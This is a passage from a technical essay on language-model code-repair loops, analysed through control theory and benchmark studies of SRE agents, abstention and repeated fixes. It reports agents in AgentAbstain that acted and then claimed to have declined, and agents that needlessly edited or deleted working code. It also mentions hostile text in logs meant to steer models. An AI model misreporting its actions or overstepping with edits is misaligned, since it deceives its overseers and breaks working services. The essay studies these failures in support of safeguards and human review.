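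A proportional controller does nothing when the error is zero, but a language model asked to review a healthy checkout may still propose a change. Some changes to correct code break it, and the rate at which this happens is discussed below, along with limits on repeated attempts. To leave a healthy system alone, the loop needs ordinary code that decides whether to call the model at all.

Finally, the calculations assume that a later correction can cancel an earlier one. An autoscaler that adds one server too many can remove it. Reverting a patch restores the old code, but it doesn't correct any orders that the patch saved with the wrong total. The discussion of releasing repairs below covers this problem.

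### How much a model's fixes vary

A proportional controller that receives the same error twice makes the same correction twice. Er, İlhan and Kuran (2025), in *Analyzing the Instability of Large Language Models in Automated Bug Injection and Correction*, tested how far this holds for bug fixing. They took 20 short Python programs from QuixBugs, a collection of faulty algorithms with tests, and repeatedly gave GPT-4 the same prompt for each program. They collected three fixes at each of three temperatures, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. The results for individual programs add up as follows:

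| Temperature | Correct fixes, out of 60 | Bugs fixed every time | Bugs fixed sometimes | Bugs never fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 | 11 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 1 | 37 | 8 | 10 | 2 |

Er and colleagues conclude that higher temperatures make repairs less reliable. The evidence is weak, because the totals at the lowest and highest temperatures differ by only five fixes, which could easily be chance. The first row is more informative, because it shows that even at temperature 0, which should make the model as repeatable as possible, it fixed seven of the 20 bugs in some runs and failed in others.

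GPT-4 is now an old model. Jiang and colleagues tested newer ones, running each three times on the same 100 issues. Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 16 of the issues in some runs but not others, GPT-5 solved 14 this way and Gemini 3 Pro solved 7. The researchers also ran the tests three times on every patch, and each patch got the same verdict every time, so the variation came from the models. All three shares are well below GPT-4's 35 percent, although the programs in this study were much larger.

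More recent models may vary less between runs. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark for building web applications, repeated its full evaluation three times. Claude Fable 5's average grade had a standard deviation of 0.004, against about 0.025 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. But individual results can change even when the average is stable, and the owner of a repair loop cares whether it fixes a particular bug.

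Two other evaluations give evidence of how much results on individual tasks vary between runs. In *Chronos Enables Code Agents to Reason over Software Evolution* (2026), one agent attempted all 500 SWE-bench Verified issues five times and solved between 79.6 and 80.6 percent each time. If every issue had an independent 80 percent chance of success in each run, the solve rate would have a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points. The observed figure was 0.37, so the outcome was probably almost fixed for most issues and uncertain for a minority. Outcomes also varied in *WatchPoint* (2026), where 113 of 980 web development tasks passed in one run and failed in the other, although both runs were identical first attempts at temperature 0.

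Even at temperature 0, a model's output can vary between runs because of differences in rounding, parallel processing and how requests are grouped on shared hardware. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that runs on the same issue often diverged within the first few percent of their text, then followed different strategies. One of their stronger agents, built on the model Devstral 2, solved 63.5 percent of issues on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 76.2 percent of issues at least once, but only 49.1 percent every time.

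A loop can benefit from the gap between the last two figures only if it can recognise a good fix. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, with 52 identical runs for each pairing of agent and model. Results typically varied more between runs of the same pairing than between the averages of the six pairings. Keeping the best of three attempts reliably gave a better program, as long as the selection first rejected attempts that broke the task's data rules, because those had the highest scores.

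Whether a repair succeeds depends on how the buggy code is written as well as on chance. In *HEJ-Robust*, Rabbi (2026) rewrote buggy Java programs without changing their meaning and gave them to five models trained specifically for repair. Performance fell by more than half under several of the rewrites. General-purpose models may be less affected, but the result matters for a loop that edits the same program repeatedly, because each patch changes the code the next repair starts from.

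For the shop, one successful rehearsal therefore proves little, because the model may write the one-line fix for the expired voucher on one run and the version with three retries on another.

### Adaptive control and the Rohrs counterexample

Control engineers have experience with loops that change themselves. In adaptive control, an inner loop corrects the system while an outer loop monitors the inner loop's performance and retunes it. Litoiu and colleagues give the simple example of a thermostat that changes its own target temperature by time of day. More advanced designs adjust the controller's gain, so that one controller can suit an aircraft at many speeds and altitudes.

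By around 1980 researchers had proved several such designs stable. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, then showed that small departures from the proofs' assumptions could make them unstable. The system in their main simulation is nearly

y′ = −y + 2u

where y is the output, y′ is its rate of change and u is the control signal. Feedback of strength K, u = −Ky, gives y′ = −(1 + 2K)y. A larger K makes a deviation die away faster, and no K is too large.

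The simulated system also had a second part, which reacted about fifteen times as fast and which the controller's design ignored. Engineers routinely leave out such details because every physical system has some. Much like the late measurement in the previous section, this one limits how high the gain can go. With the second part included, the equations give a stable loop only for K below about 17. The simulation started with K at 0.65, which seemed well within that limit.

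The outer loop compared the measured output with the output of an ideal model and changed K at a rate equal to the error times the measured output:

K′ = e·y

Rohrs and colleagues then added a small, steady oscillation, 0.5 sin 8t, to the measurement. The oscillation appeared in both the error e and the measurement y, so their product contained a squared sine wave, which is never negative. K therefore kept rising as long as the oscillation lasted. No value of K could remove the oscillation completely, so the error driving the adjustment never disappeared.

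For a long time the output seemed to have settled, apart from a small ripple, while K drifted upwards. Eventually K passed the ceiling and the system became unstable. A smaller disturbance only delayed this. The time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the ripple's size, so halving the ripple quadruples the time.

The proofs were correct, but they assumed that the designer knew the basic structure of the system exactly and that nothing disturbed the system. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence. When a journal published their paper in 1985, the editor noted that it had "spurred much discussion" for years and added a commentary by Karl Åström, a leading figure in the field. Anderson describes the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and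 their Resolution* (2005).

That attempt failed, and later designs restricted the outer loop. Some stop adapting while the error is no larger than the disturbances the designer expects. Others pull the gains slowly back towards a trusted value or set hard limits on them. A timeline by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) shows wide industrial use of adaptive control and renewed interest in aerospace, and its most recent milestone is guaranteed robustness margins. An MIT thesis, *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, still described practically meaningful margins as an open problem decades after the theory's foundations were laid.

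Rosa, Shamma and colleagues, in *Stability Overlay for Adaptive Control Laws Applied to Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, took a different approach in 2009. They left the adaptive algorithm almost unchanged and added a second algorithm that could veto its choices. It works as follows:

- The designer divides the possible gains into a finite set of controllers.
- After each trial period, the overlay checks whether the system's recent inputs and outputs have shrunk sufficiently, with an allowance for disturbances.
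- If they have not, it disqualifies the controller that was in use.
- If every controller has failed, it readmits them all, with longer trials and a larger allowance.

The overlay needs no model of the system. The proof requires only bounded disturbances, enough visibility into the system's state, and at least one controller in the set that works. On the Rohrs example, the overlay reached a stabilising controller after two switches. A short trial can disqualify a good controller before it has had time to work, but a long trial keeps a bad controller running for longer.

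### Where the comparison with code repair holds

The slow drift has a close counterpart in software. The checkout failed on 0.2 percent of orders before the library update. Suppose those failures come from dropped connections at customers' banks, and a manager tightens the target from 0.5 to 0.1 percent. No change to the checkout can meet the new target. The loop measures an error rate above target on every pass and keeps patching, adding a longer timeout, another retry, or another caught exception. The error rate barely moves, so the dashboard looks steady. But each patch makes failing orders occupy the servers for longer, until the servers run out of capacity on a busy Saturday.

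The remedies carry over in part. A loop can be set to leave code unpatched while errors stay within their normal range, and to stop after a set amount of change since a person last reviewed the program. According to Anderson's survey, what an engineer learns about a system under one controller is valid only for a limited range of other controllers. This applies directly to code, since measurements from before a patch may be a poor guide to the system after it.

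Hard limits and the overlay are harder to carry over to code repair. Gains are numbers, so a designer can cap them or move them to the nearest permitted value, and they usually change gradually. Patches have no natural order or distance between them, and a single patch can take down a healthy service. The overlay also needs a finite set of controllers, at least one of which works. A shop's past releases form such a set when an update introduced the fault, but not when the supplier has changed its replies, because every past release then fails.

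A language model should be better than the adaptive controllers of the 1980s at recognizing problems that come from outside the system. Those controllers' outer loop had only a few signals to work from, so it could not distinguish a badly tuned gain from an outside disturbance. A model can read the failed orders, see that the banks dropped the connections, and report that no patch will help, but it may not do so reliably. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, all 900 attempts ended with a submission, including the 243 that failed. The models read far more text in failed attempts than in successful ones, and the researchers describe repetitive debugging where stopping early would have been better. A benchmark gives no credit for declining to answer, so a loop that rewards well-founded refusals might get more of them.

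## Deciding when the loop should act

A repair loop has to decide when to investigate and, separately, when to change the system. Weak evidence is enough to start an investigation, since a needless one wastes computing time. The loop needs much stronger evidence before it makes a repair, because a needless repair can break a working service.

### Choosing the trigger

The trigger is the condition that starts the model, and ordinary code should check it. The best triggers are based on harm to users, such as failed orders. In *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues describe Google's practice in site reliability engineering (SRE), the discipline of keeping large services running. They warn that statistical anomalies in system metrics often have no effect on users, and that a feature launch or an ordinary shift in traffic can look like a failure. Google therefore also uses a language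 model to group complaints from support tickets, forums and social media into suspected outages. Complaints can reveal faults that no metric measures, such as a patch that confirms orders without saving them.

Most loops run when an alert fires. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark that runs agents against a live system, instead starts them at fixed intervals, so that each gets the same number of chances to act however many alerts arrive. Fixed intervals could help a real loop too, because a large outage may set off hundreds of alerts, and starting a session for each could produce hundreds of competing repairs. However, they also delay the response. With a ten-minute interval, a fault waits five minutes on average before the loop checks for it. A reasonable compromise is to start a session on the first alert and add later alerts to the same investigation.

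### Telling a fault from noise

At night, the checkout handles fifty orders an hour. Normally 0.2 percent of them fail, but the voucher fault raises that to 4 percent. The table shows how three possible triggers would perform if the fault were present in one night hour in a thousand.

| Failed orders needed, out of 50 | Healthy hours that set off the trigger | Faulty hours that set off the trigger | Triggers that indicate a real fault |
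|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 9.5% | 87% | 1% |
| 2 or more | 0.46% | 60% | 12% |
| 3 or more | 0.015% | 32% | 69% |

The first trigger catches most faulty hours, but 99 percent of its alarms are false. The third trigger's alarms are usually correct, but it misses two-thirds of faulty hours. A loop can use the first trigger to start an investigation and require more evidence before a repair. Investigations would then start about once every ten night hours. These two thresholds separate investigating from repairing, unlike the two in hysteresis.

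To gather more evidence, the loop can wait to see whether the disturbance ends by itself, as many do, but customers keep losing orders in the meantime. It can also place test orders. Fifty ordinary test orders would miss a fault that one order with an expired voucher would reproduce. Choosing that test requires a hypothesis about the cause, which is a good reason to let the model investigate before allowing it to repair anything.

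### Investigating without acting

According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, Google's alert system takes about two minutes to collect recent changes, related anomalies and similar past incidents, and attaches them to the alert with links to the source data. It has read-only access. Google also tested a tool that suggests a probable cause and ways to verify it, and found that these suggestions alone cut the average time to mitigate an incident by 10 percent.

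*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes a similar agent for Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. The agent completes about 250 investigations a month, with a median time of 13.6 minutes, and 96.9 percent of its tool calls are read-only. In one case, an alarm on a new model looked like a capacity shortage affecting the whole model. The agent matched each error to the record of where the request went and found that 96.5 percent of the errors came from two isolated groups of servers. The cause was uneven quotas, which exposed a bug in another system. A loop that acted on the alarm alone would probably have added capacity in the wrong places.

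The Kiro team still restricts what the agent can do. It has read-only access by default, and requests for administrator access are refused. It may not resolve a ticket or change its severity, and it must rule out other explanations before settling on a cause. It may draft a fix, but only as a code review that a person must approve. In another case, the agent took under 14 minutes in the middle of the night to narrow a fault down to a production bug or capacity scaling, then left the on-call engineer to choose between escalating the problem and fixing the bug. The team's figures measure speed and access rather than accuracy, so they support using the agent to investigate but do not show that it could safely make repairs.

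Even a read-only agent needs limits on what it can access, because logs can contain hostile text written to steer the model, as USENIX's *AI Agents for Incident Response* warns.

### The rule for acting

Suppose the investigation has produced a diagnosis and a repair to match. Let p be the probability that the diagnosis is correct. A correct repair averts a loss B, and a wrong one causes damage D. Compared with doing nothing, the average gain from acting is

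pB − (1 − p)D

This is positive when p(B + D) is greater than D, so the loop should act only if

p > D/(B + D)

For example, if B is $10,000 and D is $30,000, p must be above 30/40, or 0.75. Acting would lose $2,000 on average at p = 0.7 and gain $2,000 at p = 0.8.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of D to B. If an easily reversed action would do damage of 2, the threshold drops to 2/12, or about 0.17. This is why engineers often roll back a suspicious update before they understand the fault. Palcuie recommends doing this where rollbacks are easy, then checking whether the errors have gone down.

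D also changes with circumstances. Papapanagiotou and colleagues point out that diverting traffic from a group of servers may be harmless on a normal day and dangerous during a regional peak. If the peak raises D from 30 to 90, the threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.9. Google's system assesses the risk of each proposed action based on current releases, open incidents and the time of day. If the risk is too high, the system requests human approval instead of acting automatically.

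The formula compares acting now with not acting at all, but the loop can also investigate further. Suppose one more test would show whether the diagnosis is correct. At p = 0.8, acting immediately gains 2 on average. Testing first and acting only if the diagnosis is correct gains 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, minus the harm from the delay. The test is worth running if that harm is less than 6.

An average is a poor guide when the owner could not survive the worst outcome, such as the loss of every customer record. The loop should not be allowed to take any action that could cause such an outcome, whatever the value of p.

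### SREGym: how often agents find the cause

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents diagnose and repair faults in live systems. Its 90 failure scenarios run on applications such as a social network, a hotel booking service and a train ticket service. The faults range from wrong settings and buggy code to failing disks. An agent can read metrics, logs and traces and run commands that change the system. It first submits a diagnosis, which a language model grades against a nine-question checklist, and then tries to repair the system. A program checks whether the system has recovered. On a sample of 100 diagnoses, the grading model agreed with a human expert 95 percent of the time.

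The researchers tested Stratus, an agent built for operations work, and two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Each attempted every scenario three times, with and without noise. The noise consisted of harmless disturbances, such as a restarted component or a few dropped requests. Every five minutes, the benchmark injected two kinds at random, each for two minutes. The table gives success rates without noise, then with it.

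| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful mitigation | Both in the same run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% / 51.5% | 78.5% / 61.1% | 54.8% / 39.6% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% / 38.1% | 40.4% / 41.9% | 27.4% / 26.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% / 62.6% | 75.6% / 76.3% | 60.7% / 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% / 59.3% | 63.7% / 61.9% | 53.3% / 45.9% |

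Diagnosis succeeded in 38.1 to 72.6 percent of runs and mitigation in 40.4 to 78.5 percent. Noise made diagnosis worse for every pairing, by about ten percentage points for three of them. Clark and colleagues attribute this to agents treating the first plausible anomaly as the cause. In one scenario, a web shop's front end lacked a setting it needed. Stratus attributed the failure to a low memory limit on a different component, Claude Code attributed it to the tracing system, and neither inspected the front end. In another, the database password was wrong. One agent mentioned the password command several times as a possible cause but finally diagnosed a lack of memory.

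The agents did much worse on 13 scenarios with kinds of failure that earlier benchmarks lacked. Without noise, Claude Code both diagnosed and fixed 60.8 percent of the scenarios taken from older benchmarks but only 28.2 percent of these. For Codex, the rate fell from 57.8 to 15.4 percent. The exact figures are unreliable because the group is small and Claude Code did better on it with noise (48.7 percent) than without, but the drop is large and consistent enough to take seriously.

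Some of the new scenarios are metastable failures, in which an overload outlasts its trigger. In one, a hotel booking service gives each connection 50 milliseconds and allows 30 retries. The benchmark sends it 3,000 requests a second, then briefly occupies the processors, which sets off a retry storm. Each metastable scenario combines an application fault with a resource limit that produces no error message. The agents reliably found the application fault, but none identified both the fault and the limit. Codex once found the resource limit, then dismissed the application fault as a side effect. Agents sometimes ended such a failure by correcting the setting and restarting the services, which cleared the excess traffic. In one failed run, the agent blamed a network delay rule that did not exist and never restarted anything.

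Other scenarios contain two independent faults at once. In one, a scheduling error stops a monitoring component while a wrong network port breaks the service that identifies users. The agent should fix the port first, because users notice only that fault. Clark and colleagues give no separate success rate for concurrent failures, but report that agents tended to reach partial conclusions. A loop that stops at the first confirmed fault would do the same, so the loop should check whether its diagnosis explains all the symptoms.

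The largest application has 40 services, while the biggest companies run thousands, and real noise is more varied. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released stronger models since. The scores are more useful for showing where diagnosis goes wrong than for predicting how often a current agent will fail.

### Why a benchmark average cannot stand in for p

Without noise, Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 mitigated 78.5 percent of failures, which is above the threshold of 0.75 for letting the agent act when B = 10 and D = 30. But the same agent mitigated 83.3 percent of the scenarios from older benchmarks and only 59.0 percent of the 13 new ones. The average depends on the benchmark's mixture of faults, and an alert does not indicate which kind of fault caused it.

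Even within one kind of fault, p depends on the evidence in each case, but a benchmark average assigns every case the same value. An agent has strong evidence about a checkout fault if it places two test orders, one with an expired voucher and one without, and only the order with the voucher fails. It has much weaker evidence if it has merely noticed an update shortly before the errors began.

A correct diagnosis also does not guarantee a working repair. Across the agents in SREGym, mitigation succeeded in 68 to 89 percent of runs after a correct diagnosis and in 22 to 62 percent after a wrong one. For Codex without noise, it succeeded in 76 percent of runs after a correct diagnosis. If every failed repair did the full damage D, Codex's probability of success would barely exceed a threshold of 0.75, even if its diagnosis were certain to be correct. Many failed repairs do less harm than that,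 but p should be the probability that the repair works, not just that the diagnosis is correct.

Asking the model how sure it is does not solve the problem. Bi, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, gave models the evidence from official investigations of accidents and vehicle defects. Gemini 3.8 Flash named the right cause in 84 percent of cases, but in 91 percent of its answers it presented something as established that the evidence only suggested. It also declared solved 17 of the 41 cases that investigators had left undetermined. When the researchers removed the evidence behind a conclusion, the model declared cases solved only 7 percentage points less often than when they removed the same amount of other evidence.

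Training can reduce overstatement. When Bi and colleagues trained a much smaller model on examples of careful investigations, the share of its answers that contained overstatements fell from 97 to 35 percent. The training data included server incidents, but the main test did not, so it is uncertain how much a repair loop would improve.

Numerical confidence did no better in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026). Models gave a confidence level with each action they proposed to take on a computer system, and 87 percent of those levels were in the top tenth of the scale. The levels distinguished safe actions from unsafe ones about as well as chance. The test was hard because the models could not see the changes that made some actions unsafe, but a repair loop often can't see such changes either.

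### Correlation mistaken for cause

Several runs can also agree on a wrong answer. One example Palcuie gave at a London conference in March 2026 concerned the cache where Anthropic's servers keep intermediate results for each prompt. If the servers lose the cache, they have to process many prompts again, and the graphs show requests doubling at the moment errors appear. Each time Palcuie asked Claude about such a graph, Claude answered that demand had risen and the service needed more servers, when the real problem was the lost cache.

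Palcuie corrected this mistake six or seven times. A written instruction fixes this case but not similar ones, and Palcuie worries that a new colleague would believe the wrong explanation. Repeated sampling would have made the wrong answer look more certain. A better safeguard is to look for a measurement that would differ depending on which explanation is correct. Here, the number of incoming customer requests should show whether demand had risen.

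Claude can also interpret the evidence better than an engineer. On New Year's Eve, Palcuie asked it about a rise in server errors. Claude traced them to requests with exactly 22 images, found about 200 accounts sending them, and then found roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same way. It concluded that the real problem was fraud. Palcuie would have reported a software bug and not alerted the team that handles account abuse. A loop limited to repairing code would have fixed the error and left the accounts alone.

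A list of recent changes helps identify possible causes, and Anthropic keeps one for this purpose. Palcuie treats the model's matches as candidates that still need investigation. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes a later case in which about 44 tests had stopped running. Claude found that they had disappeared when a feature flag (a switch that enables or disables a function) was turned on that morning. Timing alone is the kind of evidence that misled Claude about the cache, but a flag is easy to test. If the tests return when an engineer turns the flag off and disappear again when it is turned back on, there is much stronger evidence that the flag is the cause.

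### Whether agents know when to abstain

A loop might let the model decide whether to act and instruct it to hold back when in doubt. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is safe to carry out, and the other is almost identical but contains one reason not to proceed, such as a missing detail, conflicting evidence or a broken tool. An agent passes only if it handles both correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

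The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5 percent of the pairs. On average, models succeeded on 80.6 percent of the tasks they should have carried out and 59.1 percent of those they should have declined. They were no more cautious when an action would change something than when the task only required information. On some tasks, the reason to stop appeared only during the work. In 74 percent of the failures on those tasks, the agent went ahead after a tool's output had already included the warning.

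Liu and colleagues found that how well a model completed tasks was a weak predictor of how well it abstained. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at abstaining than at acting, so the imbalance is not inevitable. The tasks came from areas such as travel booking and file management, so the pass rates may differ for server repair. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. A repair loop would make the same kind of mistake if it shut down a working server before checking that a replacement can start.

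In 115 runs, agents took the action and then reported that they had declined. A loop should therefore record what happened from the tool calls rather than the model's final message. Ordinary code should also control access to any tool that changes the system. *SRE-Marathon* separates these tools from those that only read, and routes every change through a program that checks its target, enforces limits and records forbidden attempts. Google's agent hands the incident to a person, along with its findings, if it cannot identify the cause or the case falls outside its permitted range.

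### When the observation goes stale

A diagnosis that was correct when the model made it may be wrong by the time the repair runs. Suppose the model spends 14 minutes tracing the checkout errors to the voucher library and prepares to restore the old version, but an engineer releases a corrected library in the meantime. The rollback would now remove the correction. The outdated plan in the AWS outage caused damage in a similar way.

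Zheng and colleagues studied this with 16 kinds of operation, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting access. They changed the system after the model read it and before the model acted. Some changes made the action unsafe, and others were harmless. Without a check, models that never abstained would have caused an unsafe effect in 41.7 percent of decisions. The researchers chose the mix of changes, so this figure does not estimate how often the problem occurs in practice.

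They then compared three checks in a real database, each made in the same step as the write:

- The strictest blocks the action if anything at all has changed since the model looked.
- A version check blocks it if the particular record has changed.
- A condition check blocks it only if the facts that make the action safe no longer hold.

All three checks prevented every unsafe write that the test was designed to cover, while writing without a check was unsafe 45.5 percent of the time. After harmless changes, the strictest check always blocked the action, the version check blocked it 80 percent of the time, and the condition check never blocked it. For the checkout, the condition might be that the faulty library is still installed and the error rate is still above 0.5 percent.

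The loop has to check and write in one step. When researchers separated the two and made a change between them, the result was as bad as having no check. When changes came at random times, at most 0.2 percent of attempts were unsafe, so ordinary testing could easily miss the flaw.

A version check also needs a reliable record of which version the model saw. When the model supplied the version number itself, 4.9 percent of decisions led to unsafe writes, because some models gave a different number from the one they had been shown, and it happened to match the new version. When the surrounding software recorded the number, no decisions led to unsafe writes.

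The condition check can catch only hazards covered by its list of conditions. It let through all five hazards that the researchers had deliberately left off the list, such as an expired approval. The version check stopped three of these, so it is the safer choice when engineers cannot list everything that matters. Neither check detected a change in a separate table, such as a new reference to a file that the model was about to delete.

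The message a model receives after the loop blocks an action affects what the model does next. Models tried the unsafe action again in 48.2 percent of cases when they were told only that the version had changed and were shown a possibly outdated copy of the data. The rate fell to 26.6 percent when they were shown the current data, and to 1.6 percent when the message included the failed condition and its current value. These were small open models, and larger ones may respond differently, but a specific message takes almost no effort to provide.

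## Limiting how often the loop may try again

Another pass after a failed repair may fix the code, but it may also break something that worked. The repair rate is the probability that one pass makes incorrect code correct, and the damage rate is the probability that it makes correct code incorrect. The number of passes to allow depends on these two rates and on whether anything other than the model decides when the work is finished.

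### Bug fixing without tests or memory

*If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026) measured both rates in a loop with almost no safeguards. The researchers chose 20 programming-competition problems at random and, for each, 40 C++ programs that people had submitted, some correct and some not. The median program was about 40 lines long. A model received a program, fixed whatever it identified as bugs, and then received the result as if it were a new program. It had no access to tests or to a record of its earlier edits. The published prompt for single edits doesn't include the problem statement either, so the model had to infer what the program was for. The researchers ran every version against hidden tests, about 23 per problem, and counted it as correct only if it passed them all.

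They used two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and two ways of editing. In whole-file editing, the model wrote the entire corrected program. With single edits, it named the most important bug and replaced one passage. The table gives the repair rate and then the damage rate, both at temperature 0. The rates cover every pass in a run, so a run that began with a correct program also counts towards the repair rate once the model has broken it.

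| Model and type of edit | Runs that began correct | Runs that began incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, single edits | 6.2% / 29.3% | 2.3% / 26.1% |
| Gemini, whole file | 4.0% / 16.5% | 10.1% / 7.3% |
| Qwen, single edits | 4.1% / 42.4% | 0.4% / 44.0% |
| Qwen, whole file | 1.6% / 9.9% | 1.9% / 6.3% |

The damage rate was higher than the repair rate in every case except when Gemini rewrote whole files that were incorrect at the start. At temperature 0.7, with up to 100 passes per run, all the rates were lower, but the damage rate was higher than the repair rate in every case.

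Single edits did more damage than rewrites. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a rewrite lets the model keep the program's logic consistent, whereas a small edit often needs a second edit to compensate for it. A loop that limits patch size to make review easier should at least let the model change every place that one repair affects.

### Where repeated passes lead

Let r be the repair rate, d the damage rate and c(k) the share of programs that are correct after k passes. The programs that are correct after the next pass are those that were correct and survived, plus those that were incorrect and got repaired:

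c(k+1) = (1 − d)·c(k) + r·(1 − c(k))

The share stops changing when the loop breaks as many programs as it repairs, so that d·c = r·(1 − c). Solving for c gives the long-run share of correct code:

c* = r/(r + d)

For Gemini's single edits on programs that began correct, r is 0.062 and d is 0.293, so the share of correct programs approaches c* = 0.062/(0.062 + 0.293), or about 17 percent. Each pass multiplies the distance from c* by 1 − r − d, which here is 0.645. If all the programs start correct, 71 percent are correct after one pass, 52 percent after two, 27 percent after five and 18 percent after ten.

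This has the same form as the earlier web server calculation, with r + d in place of the gain g. Since r + d lies between 0 and 2, the share converges except at those two extremes. A control engineer would call this loop stable but inaccurate, because it settles far from its target.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same result for models that revise their own answers. They measured the two rates in a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the measured accuracy across eight models and eight sets of questions. Only one set involved writing code, and the models are now old, but the test suggests that the two rates can describe a loop's average behaviour fairly well.

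For the bug-fixing experiment, 17 percent is only a rough guide. An exact formula would give the same result whether runs began with correct or incorrect code, but the rates from incorrect starts give 8 percent for the same model and type of edit. For Gemini's whole-file edits, the two kinds of start give 20 and 58 percent. One likely reason is that "incorrect" covers very different programs. Code that the model has just broken may be one edit away from working, while a submission built on the wrong algorithm may need replacing. Also, at temperature 0 the model should treat the same program the same way every time, so a correct program that it leaves unchanged once should stay unchanged, whereas the formula includes a new risk of damage at every pass.

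The formula is more useful as a test of whether to make another pass at all. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (Gao, Yang and Yang, 2026) points out that a pass lowers the expected share of correct code whenever that share is above r/(r + d), even if the repair rate r is much higher than the damage rate d. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), Llama 3.1 70B answered yes/no questions about short texts and then reconsidered each answer. It corrected 35 percent of its wrong answers and changed only 5.4 percent of its right answers to wrong ones, so the threshold was 87 percent. But 89 percent of its answers were initially right, and the second pass reduced this to 88 percent.

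Most of the code in a running service works, so a repair loop usually reviews far more correct components than faulty ones. Suppose 99 percent of the components are correct and the model repairs 80 percent of the faulty ones. A pass then fixes more components than it breaks only if the damage rate, the share of correct components the model breaks, is below about 0.8 percent. If the loop instead calls the model only after a test has reproduced a failure, nearly all the code the model sees is faulty, so even a model with a high damage rate will break little working code.

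### Edits that undo each other

At temperature 0, a program that returns to an earlier version will go through the same changes again, so Wang-Lin and colleagues stopped each run when a version reappeared. Some runs had entered a cycle. Others ended because the model found no more bugs, replaced a passage with an identical one, or tried to replace text that wasn't in the program. Sometimes the model's output degenerated into repetitive comments, which happened more often with single edits than with whole files.

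One of these cycles had two steps and involved a program that calculated the length of part of an address. Gemini removed a "+ 1" from the calculation in the first pass and put it back in the second. Both times, its explanation supported the opposite edit. An engineer who read only the explanations could easily miss the cycle, but comparing the code would reveal it at once.

Single edits led to more and longer cycles than whole-file edits. Some cycles contained both correct and incorrect versions, so the program would alternate between working and failing for as long as the loop ran. The system oscillates even though it has no delay and no other controller. Hysteresis would not help, because no measurement is crossing a threshold.

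Wang-Lin and colleagues also looked for what drives the editing inside Qwen. They asked it whether each program contained a bug and recorded its internal activations (the numbers the network computes as it reads). They then averaged the activations for programs to which it assigned over 90 percent probability of a bug, did the same for those to which it assigned over 90 percent probability of no bug, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. Subtracting some of this direction while the model worked stopped the loop, so every correct program stayed correct but no incorrect one was repaired. Adding it made the model look for more bugs, but the model often tried to replace code that didn't exist, which ended the run.

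The direction seems to represent the model's assessment that code has a bug, whether or not it does. After the direction was subtracted, Qwen classified a program as correct even though it printed "Hello, Word!" instead of "Hello, World!" An operator with access to a model's internals could use the direction to make the model edit less, but this would prevent useful repairs as well as harmful edits.

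### Whether newer models leave working code alone

Both of those models are small. Larger models write much better code but still tend to edit code that needs no change. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave agents 200 real reports of bugs that had already been correctly fixed. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, needlessly changed program code in 35 to 65 percent of cases. Only one model was tested at several levels of reasoning effort, and more reasoning made little difference.

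Instructions mattered more, but telling Sonnet 4.6 to reproduce the bug first had almost no effect. Also telling it to make no changes if the bug was gone raised the share of cases it correctly left alone from 65 to 80.5 percent. Sonnet detected that the bug was gone about equally often under both instructions, so the improvement came from explicitly telling it to do nothing in that case. But when the researchers put a faulty fix in place, Sonnet wrongly left the code alone in 81 percent of cases with the added instruction, compared with 71 percent without it. Like the internal direction in Qwen, the instruction reduced editing in general, not only harmful edits.

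Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, tested more recent models on five correct pull requests, with five runs for each. When asked to review the changes and fix any problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 edited the code in 64 percent of runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in all of them. Claude Fable 5.1 edited it in 80 percent and deleted the new feature in the rest. When told instead to fix the findings of an external checker, which reported none, no model changed anything. This shows that these models will stop when something external determines that the work is finished. However, the two instructions differed and Wynter's company sells the checker, so the result doesn't show that the checker itself prevents needless edits.

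Some unnecessary edits are harmless. *TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark built on numerical computing software, comes closer to measuring damage. Between 16.1 and 36.7 percent of the patches by recent Claude and Codex agents broke at least one existing test. The newest Claude agent had the lowest rate, down from 27.1 percent for its predecessor. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), which gives agents long chains of requests, breaking what already worked was the most common new failure for nine of ten models. None of these studies measures both rates over repeated passes on unchanged requirements, so none provides a figure for current models to replace the 17 percent.

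### When a validator guides each retry

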